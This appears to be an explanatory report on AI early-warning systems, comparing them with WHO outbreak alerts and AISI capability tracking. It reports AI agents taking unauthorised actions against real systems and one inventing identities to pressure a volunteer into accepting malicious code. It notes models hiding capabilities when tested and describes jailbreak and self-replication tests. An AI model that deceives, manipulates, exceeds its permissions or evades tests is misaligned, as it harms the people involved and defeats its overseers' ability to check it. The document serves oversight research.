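# Early warning of AI risks and the international assessment of disputed claims about AI capabilities

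## What an early-warning system for AI risk does

An early-warning system is a standing arrangement that gathers signs of coming harm, checks them, and alerts people who can act in time. Governments run such systems for storms, floods and disease outbreaks. Since about 2023, researchers, AI developers and governments have tried to build something similar for artificial intelligence. Their concerns include AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems that their operators can no longer correct or switch off. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps using software tools.

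*Early warning system*, a reference definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, an authoritative warning from an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one fails, the whole system can fail. AI also needs verification, because its risks are harder to read impartially than a flood. Towns on both banks of a river accept the reading from its gauge, but in AI the reading is usually a claim by a developer, a government, a hired tester or a critic, who often has something to gain or lose from it. An early-warning system for AI therefore has five steps: monitoring, threshold, verification, alert and response.

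### From a sign to an action

Monitoring means repeatedly measuring an indicator, something whose change may come before a harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing the models themselves, and *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) presented the idea on Google DeepMind's website. The proposal separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself. As a rule of thumb, it says developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it acted against its makers' intentions. To gain lead time, developers test smaller and older models before a large training run and try to forecast what the new model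 will do, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run.

A threshold is a value of an indicator, set in advance, that triggers a stated action. It has to be below the level people fear, because a model can improve considerably between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's solution, a set of "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that in a government-led project, the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the threshold for calling it unacceptable. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and loss of control in AI models, wants developers to share even the precursors of a dangerous capability as soon as they find them.

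Developers can game a sharp threshold by stopping just short of it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a remedy from the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The ordinary level of safeguards would depend on measurements averaged over a recent period of weeks to a few quarters, but a dangerous result on a test declared in advance would tighten controls immediately.

Verification is a check of a claim by someone who did not make it, using evidence they can examine themselves. Shevlane and colleagues wanted internal testing, access for outside researchers and formal audits, and only the outside work counts as verification in this sense. How much it is worth depends on access. Mehta's measure of testing effort makes this explicit:

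*tested hours = Σ (hours × independence × access)*

A hundred hours of testing by a fully independent team count as 100 if the team can inspect the model's internals, and as 20 if it can only send prompts through a public interface. Mehta calls the weights illustrative placeholders, and they have no empirical basis yet. Giving less weight to testing with less access still seems right, because outside testers, including national AI institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models), often get less access than the developer's own staff.

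An alert carries the finding to people who can act on it. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) divide the work among finders, who discover a dangerous capability; coordinators, who collect and sort the reports; and defenders, such as developers and government agencies, who can respond. They worried that a researcher might publish a dangerous cyber capability before anyone has prepared for it, or that a company might tell nobody for fear of liability or of losing trade secrets. The coordinator would be based in the US Commerce Department, with 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Specialist working groups would then verify the reports and plan a response, so checking and alerting overlap. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme in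 full.

Response is the least developed part of an early-warning system. Shevlane and colleagues say that after a worrying result, a developer can study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model, delay, or pause. Mehta argues that researchers have put much effort into discovering risks and much less into making sure that discoveries lead to action. He proposes naming the responders beforehand and giving them written playbooks, with steps such as cutting a model off from the network or revoking access to it. But the 2024 proposal relied on the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, and Mehta points out that, with that order revoked, neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a mandate to demand incident reports. His own system would start as a voluntary pilot.

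Having early-warning institutions also doesn't prove that they work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates states on their capacity to monitor AI risk based on whether an official body has the task, whether it publishes assessments regularly, whether it has issued any warnings since 2024, whether it keeps records of updates, and whether a public information channel exists. None of these criteria measures accuracy, so a state could meet them all even if every warning it issued was wrong.

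### What such a system could watch

Model tests are only one source of warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. It proposes watching for seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. It calls these behaviours "indicators" and uses "indications" only for documented evidence that one has occurred.

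*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a different warning sign, the use of AI to do AI research. If agents take over much of that work, capabilities could rise faster than past trends suggest. Possible indicators include the share of code that AI writes, the number and length of experiments that agents run, their error rates, and the kinds of problems researchers give them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses international monitoring of inputs such as computing power and data.

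| Indicator | What to measure | Who holds the data | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network | Developers first; national institutes and outside testers where developers grant access | Before release; longer if testers forecast from weaker models |
| Observed model behaviour | Deception, evasion of oversight, attempts to gain access or resources | Developers, in their internal logs; researchers who run experiments | Longer for behaviour seen only in experiments, short once it appears in ordinary use |
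| Computing power | Chips, data centres, size of training runs | Chip makers, cloud companies, developers; governments in part | Long, since chips and buildings come before the model, but vague about what the model will be able to do |
| Spread through open-weight models (anyone can download, run and test them) | How soon freely available models match restricted ones | Anyone, for public releases; hosting sites, for downloads | The gap between a capability's appearance in a restricted model and in an open one |
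| Automation of AI research | Share of code and experiments that agents produce; difficulty of the tasks | Developers, almost alone | Possibly long; the link to faster progress is uncertain |
| Incidents and near misses | Harms, broken limits, narrow escapes | Developers, victims, hosting companies, regulators that receive reports | None for the first event, some for larger ones of the same type |

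As the third column shows, developers hold the earliest and most specific data, while the evidence outsiders can gather themselves tends to be late or vague. National institutes narrow this gap by testing many companies' models over time, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does to track capability trends. But they have no comparable way to see how much research a company has handed over to its own AI agents.

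Computing power also becomes a less useful indicator over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An inspector who watches only the largest buyers of chips will therefore miss a growing number of people who can build models as capable as earlier frontier models.

Mehta tries to combine several of these signs into one number for the damage that a misbehaving model could do:

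*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, with 1 representing the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. A powerful model in full isolation would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta adds a minimum value for reach, reasoning that developers can quickly connect a model to other systems. Because the scale is relative, the score of every existing model falls when a competitor launches a more autonomous agent, even though none of them has become safer. The score could be useful for comparing models at one moment, but it would be misleading as a record of danger over the years.

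### Three kinds of claim, and why people dispute them

A capability claim states that an AI system can or cannot do a given task under given conditions. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model if their test conditions differ. Results depend on elicitation, meaning the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, and on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

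The experiment in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) ran into several of these difficulties. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution and further testing. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use the internet alone. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects. The biologists used a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, which raised their results. Nobody had browsing or data-analysis tools, which probably lowered results. A 2024 study by Mouton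 and colleagues, which OpenAI discusses, had used teams, more time and a different scoring method, and found no increase in access to information. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because nobody had established how large an effect matters. OpenAI used 8 out of 10 as its level of concern and called for research into what a meaningful increase in risk would be.

It is harder to support a claim that a model cannot do something than a claim that it can, because testers may fail to find an ability only because they did not try hard enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

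The second kind of claim is that a harm occurred. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or broke the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions of both vary. People who agree that an event happened may still disagree about what caused it and how serious it was. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions against real computer systems during tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks what instructions the testers had given, because without the prompts, which the companies hold, outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay with the model's behaviour or with poorly defined limits.

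The same commentary also shows how an incident's grade can depend on the way a level is defined. IST has a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental breakdown of control, and it placed the summer's events at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. In the case that IST found most worrying, an agent in a test by the UK institute invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused. IST matched this single case to three of its seven behaviours. Yet its description of Level 4 includes "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case", alongside widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. It is unclear from the published description whether Level 4 requires all of these together, in which case Level 2 is a fair grade, or any one of them, in which case the incident belongs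 at Level 4.

A forecast that a danger is coming can't be checked against present facts. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, so a warning that assumes one of these paths is at least as uncertain as the path itself. Vague terms make forecasts even harder to assess. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" already appears in Californian legislation, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though policymakers share no workable understanding of what it means. As a result, people who agree on every observation can still disagree about whether loss of control is any nearer.

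Developers and states have interests in all three kinds of claim. A developer that stresses its model's power also advertises the model, and one that plays down the danger avoids delay and liability. States have similar motives. Ho and colleagues expected the geopolitical benefits of AI to make governments reluctant to regulate it, and expected politics to cause problems for any international commission that tried to establish a scientific position on the risks. Such interests are a reason to check a claim but not evidence that it is false.

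### "Alarmist" and "complacent"

IST complained in August 2026 that analysis of the summer's incidents had been either very alarmist or far too quick to play down their severity. People often use "alarmist" and "complacent" only to signal which side they are on. The words become useful if "alarmist" describes a claim that is stronger than its evidence and "complacent" describes one that is weaker.

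OpenAI stayed close to the data when it reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in its biology experiment and that the result was inconclusive. The differences were not statistically significant and the study did not test laboratory work, so it would be alarmist to say that GPT-4 gives people the means to make a biological weapon. It would also be complacent to say the study shows that GPT-4 is no help, because a study of that size could easily miss a real effect.

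On this definition, reviewers have to judge a warning by what its author could know at the time, not by whether the harm occurred. Someone who gives a danger a 16% chance has made no mistake if nothing happens, and someone who calls the same danger certain is alarmist even if the harm occurs. Reviewers can make this judgment only if the author stated a probability, or at least a degree of confidence.

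### The evidence dilemma

Even after a claim has been matched to its evidence, a government still has to decide what to do if that evidence is weak. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, written for the United Nations, describes the same problem.

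The main reason to act on weak evidence is that defenders need time to repair software, restrict access or prepare countermeasures. Kraprayoon and colleagues prefer reports of capabilities to reports of incidents because a capability can come to light before anyone has used it for harm. Some decisions also cannot be undone, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. In biology, where a single event could be catastrophic, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

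Critics sometimes underrate the arguments for waiting for more evidence before acting. Early rules may rely on the wrong indicator and stay in force after they stop being useful. Safeguards and delays hold back benefits in medicine and science. After repeated false alarms, people learn to ignore the next one. Evidence also improves, so a better test next month may settle a question that debate can't settle today. Kraprayoon and colleagues took these arguments seriously. In June 2024 they saw no immediate concern that existing models could meaningfully increase the danger from malicious actors, so they proposed a small reporting office that Congress could enlarge if the evidence grew stronger.

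The two sides disagree about whether better evidence will arrive before the harm does, and about how much would be lost by acting in the meantime. Neither question has a general answer, but simple arithmetic shows how the answers in a particular case should affect the decision.

### How often an alarm is true

Suppose that 2% of frontier models have some dangerous capability. A test detects it in 90% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of the models that do not. These figures are invented for the example. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 18 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore

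*18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%.*

Because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones, a test that is right 90% of the time still produces alarms that are false 84% of the time. The test flags only 10% of harmless models, but these outnumber the dangerous models it detects. Readers can easily mistake the 10% error rate for the share of alarms that are false.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. It would confirm 90% of the 18 true alarms and repeat only 10% of the 98 false ones. It helps less if the two tests share errors.

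| Models that test positive, out of 1,000 | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability that the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two tests, independent errors | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Two tests, the second repeats half of the false alarms | 16.2 | 49 | 25% |
| Two tests, identical errors | 18 | 98 | 16% |

Two institutes testing an AI model may make the same errors because they use the same public set of tasks or the same harness, or rely on a developer's account of what went wrong. Their agreement then looks like confirmation but adds little evidence. Requiring two positive results also means missing more dangerous models, 3.8 of the 20 compared with 2 for a single test.

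Reassuring results need the same treatment. If the test above finds nothing, the probability of danger falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But suppose some dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do, so the test catches only 45% of dangerous models. A clean result then lowers the probability only to about 1.2%.

These results depend on the share of models assumed to be dangerous. If it were 20% instead of 2%, a single alarm would be correct 69% of the time. Two careful people who accept the same test and result can still disagree about the alarm because they began with different estimates of how common dangerous models are, and arguing further about the test will not resolve that disagreement.

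### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

Weather forecasters have a rule for acting under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *L* the loss that the precaution would avert. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens, and not taking it costs *p × L* on average. So it pays to act when

*p > C ÷ L.*

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* describes a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. A user should take it whenever the forecast probability of the loss exceeds 10%, even if the loss is unlikely.

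The cost-loss rule also helps to interpret some of the bolder statements about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Under the rule, a 5% probability justifies any measure that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avert. Monitoring and emergency planning easily meet that standard. Judging whether a long halt to AI development meets it would also require estimates of *C* and *L*.

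Now return to the single alarm, true 16% of the time. Suppose that the danger would cost 100 units if nobody acted, and that a pause costs 30 units and averts it completely. The threshold for a pause is then 30%, so the alarm alone does not justify one. There is a cheaper step, a request for information that leads to a second, independent test and costs 1 unit. The average costs compare as follows:

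- doing nothing costs 15.5 units, the chance of danger times the loss;
- pausing at once costs 30;
- asking first, and pausing only if the second test confirms the alarm, costs about 9.3.

The last figure is the sum of three losses. The request adds 1. The second test confirms 26 of every 116 alarms, so the developer pauses about 22% of the time, which adds an average of 6.7. In 1.8 of every 116 cases the danger is real but the second test misses it, which adds 1.6. The request is the right step even though five in six alarms are false, but pausing is right only after confirmation has raised the probability of real danger to 62%.

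Here too, it matters whether the second test is independent of the first. If it repeats half of the first test's false alarms, confirmation raises the probability only to 25%, still below the 30% required for a pause. The second result then couldn't change the decision, and the money spent on it would be wasted.

The calculation assumes that the answer arrives before the harm. If it can't, the choice is between pausing now and doing nothing, and a larger possible loss justifies a pause at a lower probability. With a loss of 300 units instead of 100, the threshold drops to 10% and a single unconfirmed alarm is enough. Weather forecasters can check their numbers after a season of forecasts, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so both *C* and *L* remain estimates that interested parties will contest.

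Even inexpensive alerts can do harm if people stop responding to them. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate *q*, the share of people who act on a warning, which makes the average cost after a warning *qC + (1 − q)pL*. If *q* is constant, the best threshold is still *C ÷ L*. But if each false alarm lowers *q*, frequent warnings make later ones less effective, and the threshold for a general warning should be higher. It is therefore better to send an alarm with a 16% chance of being true to a few specialists who know that most such alarms are false than to announce it to the public.

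## How the World Health Organization handles outbreak alerts

A government that reports a disease outbreak may lose trade and tourism within days, so it has a reason to wait, play down the danger or stay silent. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are meant to get warnings out despite this. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, rewrote the regulations after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The new version took effect in June 2007, and the states amended it in 2024.

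### When a state must report

Each state keeps an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Annex 2 of the Regulations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces with the latest changes, gives officials a chart for deciding what to report. They must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or influenza of a subtype new to humans. For any other event that might concern other countries, including an illness of unknown cause, they answer four questions:

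- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. Suppose a severe pneumonia that no laboratory can explain is spreading in a city, and one of the first patients flew abroad last month. The unknown cause counts as unusual, and the patient's travel suggests a risk of international spread, so the state must report even though nobody yet knows how deadly the disease is. If fewer than two answers are yes, the state does not report yet, and officials reassess as they learn more.

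The state answers these questions about its own outbreak, and they leave room for judgement. One is whether the number of cases is "large for the given place, time or population", and an official who is reluctant to report the outbreak can decide that it is not.

A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment of an event. Annex 1 requires states to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, which would make three days in all, but Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, sets no time limit on the assessment. India, the United States and New Zealand wanted to add one, according to the proposals that WHO (2023) compiled, but the final amendments left it out.

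### When a state stays silent

Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from sources such as news stories or doctors' messages without waiting for a state to notify it. Other governments are also a source, because a state that finds an imported case should tell WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. Before acting on a report, WHO must ask the country where the outbreak is reportedly happening to verify it. Article 10 gives that country 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to send whatever information it has.

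The International Health Regulations define "verification" as a state's own confirmation of what is happening on its territory, which is a weaker meaning than the word has elsewhere in this subject. WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but it has no right to enter a country to investigate. If the state declines the offer and the risk is large enough, the Regulations say that WHO "should" share what it knows with other governments, whereas before 2024 they said only that it "may".

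WHO also keeps most of what states report confidential at first. It can share the information with other governments after it declares an emergency or confirms international spread, or when control measures look likely to fail. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for the state, but neighbouring countries may learn of a danger late.

It is hard to say how well the 24-hour rule works in practice, because people outside WHO lack the figures to tell how common late replies are. In a statement to the 2026 World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for more information on the verification requests that states had not answered in time, and why.

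### Who declares an emergency

Until 2025, WHO's highest alert was a public health emergency of international concern, defined as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Only the Director-General can declare one, after consulting the affected state. If they agree, the Director-General can declare the emergency at once. If they still disagree after 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its views and the Director-General decides. The affected state can nominate an expert to the committee and argue its case to the members, but it can't delay the meeting or veto the result.

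A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. The Regulations are also meant to limit overreaction. A state that goes beyond WHO's advice by refusing entry to travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. Fear of such restrictions is one of the main reasons to hide an outbreak, so this rule supports reporting as well as trade. But there is no penalty for breaking it or for withholding a report.

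### The 2009 influenza declaration

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico and the United States. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an international emergency on 25 April, the first under the Regulations. On 11 June she raised the alert level on a separate influenza scale to its top phase, a pandemic. Governments bought vaccine in bulk, but most patients had a mild illness and many doses went unused.

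People's Health Movement's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* records the two main allegations, that WHO had overreacted and that vaccine makers had pressed it to do so. Critics pointed out that some experts behind WHO's earlier influenza guidance had taken money from drug companies. WHO had also removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and it kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest.

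WHO's Executive Board backed a review in January 2010. The review committee's report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret, for its weak procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest, and for having no consistent measure of the pandemic's severity. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011), Chan said that a preview of the report had cleared WHO of declaring a "fake pandemic" to enrich industry. Her account was fair on corruption but left out much of the criticism.

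The reviewers were outside experts, though the Director-General had proposed the review and the Regulations let her choose the committee's members. The rules protected the reviewers' independence by requiring the committee's consent for any change to the report and allowing any member to attach a dissent.

Whether 2009 was a false alarm depends on how people understood the alert. The influenza phases measured how far the virus had spread, and it had spread around the world, but many people thought "pandemic" described how deadly it was. WHO counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, while Dawood and colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2012) that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the first year. Separate grades for spread and severity would have removed much of the confusion, but not the suspicion that secrecy had caused.

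### The weeks before the COVID-19 declaration

Eleven years later the complaint was that WHO had been too slow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO staff in China find a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website about cases of pneumonia; WHO's monitoring of open sources picks up a report of the same cluster |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | Chinese officials send WHO information about the cluster |
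| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets on both days and divides; WHO makes no declaration |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and advises a declaration; Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declares an emergency |

Unofficial sources gave WHO the first sign of the outbreak before any formal notification, and WHO asked about it within a day. The reply took two days, twice the limit, and WHO had no way to enforce the deadline or inspect the outbreak itself.

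Committee members who opposed a declaration on 23 January thought it was too early, partly because they could only choose between an emergency and no emergency. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021, concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, about eight days before WHO declared an emergency. The panel was more critical of the many governments that did little during February, after WHO had issued its strongest alert.

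### What the 2024 amendments changed

The amendments added a level above the international emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency must be caused by a communicable disease and need rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. It must also have, or be at high risk of having, three effects: wide spread within several states, more patients than their health systems can handle, and substantial social or economic disruption. There is still no formal level below the international emergency of the kind that the committee wanted in January 2020.

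Other changes are smaller. Officials must now put clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause through the Annex 2 questions, a case the old text covered only in general terms. For events that states can't yet assess, the wording has changed from "may" consult WHO to "should". A new committee of all the states supports implementation, but under its rules it is "non-punitive".

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was an early test of the amended system. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus on 15 May 2026, and Tedros declared an emergency two days later, with the affected states' cooperation and before the Emergency Committee had met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons: the affected province had only eight confirmed cases but 246 suspected ones, Uganda had two confirmed cases, and eight of the first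 13 samples had tested positive. He inferred that the outbreak might be much larger than reported, listed the remaining uncertainties, and found that it was not a pandemic emergency. The announcement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa. When a second test came back negative, WHO corrected the text and printed the old and new wording together. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November.

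Those two days show how quickly a declaration can follow when the affected states cooperate. Comparing them with the month in 2020 would be unfair, though, because doctors already knew this virus and could test for it.

Third World Network (2026), a policy research group, counts 11 rejections of the amendments and two reservations when they took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Italy also rejected the amendments, and New Zealand followed in March 2026. Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter article hostile to the amendments, counts New Zealand as the twelfth state to reject them and names Argentina as another. Slovakia's government agreed on 11 March to reject them (TASR, *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision*, 2026).

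The objection to the amendments was mostly about sovereignty. The claim that WHO could now dictate health policy is weak, because the text still defines its recommendations as non-binding. There is more basis for objecting to the new legal duties, such as setting up a national authority and maintaining wider health capacities. The states that rejected the amendments remain under the earlier rules, so two versions are now in force.

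### What carries over to AI

An AI warning body could copy WHO's right to act on unofficial reports. If it had to wait for developers to notify it, it would often hear nothing. Security researchers, hosting companies and employees could give the first warning, and the developer would then have to respond. WHO normally tells governments where a report came from and keeps the source confidential only when it has good reason, but an employee who reports on an AI company would need confidentiality by default.

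Reply deadlines would also work for AI, provided they run from when the developer receives the request, not from when it finishes its own assessment. Some AI laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents. A public record of late replies would add pressure on developers without requiring a power to punish them.

Graded alerts would also help with AI, but the history of the Regulations suggests that the scale should include a bottom grade for the weakest evidence. That grade could mean only "we have asked for a second test". Severity and certainty should have separate ratings, so that readers don't mistake a possible catastrophe for an established one. The easiest feature to adopt is publishing the reasons for each decision, along with what the testers found, what they don't know, who advised on the decision and what interests those advisers have.

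The Annex 2 questions would need rewriting for AI. Developers offer most frontier models online in many countries, so the answer to the question about international spread would almost always be yes. A yes to any other question would then trigger a report, and the body would receive a great many reports.

### Virus samples and private models

Laboratories in different countries can examine the same virus, an advantage that public health has over AI. Even if a government hides its early patients, other countries can test their own once the outbreak crosses a border. Thailand could identify the new coronavirus in a traveller without China's permission, and Uganda confirmed its own Ebola cases.

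Countries also dispute access to samples. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007, arguing that rich countries used them to make vaccines that it couldn't afford. WHO's BioHub, a voluntary exchange, has arranged 25 shipments of samples to 13 laboratories, according to allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* (2026). States are still negotiating a binding system for sharing samples and the benefits from them, and the new date for a decision is May 2027, or a special session before then (WHO, 2026).

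Outsiders have no such second route to a private AI model. Before release, only people the developer admits can test it. After release, anyone with an account can send it prompts, but the developer can change the model, filter its answers or close the account, and outsiders can't inspect its internals without permission. An institute abroad that doubts a developer's claim therefore has to ask that developer for access. Open-weight models are the exception, because laboratories in any country can hold exact copies. This also makes their tests easier to compare than tests on a virus that mutates as it spreads.

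## The UK AI Security Institute's tracking of capability trends

Much of the public evidence on how fast AI capabilities grow comes from the few organisations that developers allow to test their private models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one of these organisations, began testing models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gave the first public account of how the results had changed. AISI has since revised its best-known number, the doubling time for cyber tasks, and one of its forecasts is now out of date.

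### What the institute measures

AISI's main security indicators cover cyber skills, biology and chemistry, the abilities a model would need to copy itself, and the strength of safeguards. In cyber, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of the tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level. Two years later, the best models completed about half, and in 2025 one model became the first to complete a task that normally requires ten years' experience.

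AISI tests models in biology and chemistry with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models now score up to 60% higher than the biologists in relative terms, which means a score of about 61%. AISI also asks models to write laboratory instructions, which an automated judge marks out of ten. A mark below five means something essential is missing. To check the marking, AISI had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory.

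One AISI study asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. If 20% of the internet group succeeded (odds of one to four), multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 54% with frontier models, or 2.7 times as high. That would still be a large effect, and a clearer one than OpenAI found with GPT-4 in 2024, though the tasks differed.

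AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer many kinds of forbidden request. The time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. The comparison covers only two models and only biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the expert's work, the hours an expert needs will become a poor measure of safety.

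### Self-replication

To track self-replication, AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to spread copies of itself. These skills include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 tests AISI uses to measure the trend, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

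RepliBench tests each skill separately and, where possible, uses simulated payment processors and cloud companies. AISI reasons that a model that fails these tests probably can't replicate itself, but doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. Low scores were therefore good grounds for reassurance. Higher scores give less reassurance, but they don't show that a model could spread in the real world.

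The average also hides the difficulty of doing everything in sequence. If a model had to get through four stages and passed each 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four in

*0.6⁴ ≈ 13%*

of attempts. The real models were uneven. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions. The 60% figure is now old, and the summaries of AISI's posts up to late October 2026 mention no newer one.

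### From task scores to a doubling time

AISI's measurement of the cyber trend starts with a suite of short, self-contained tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as taking apart unfamiliar software and exploiting flaws in websites. AISI gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

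AISI then runs each model on the suite. Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a time horizon of 16 minutes. This figure applies only to similar tasks and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

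Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)*

Here *H₀* is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time in months.

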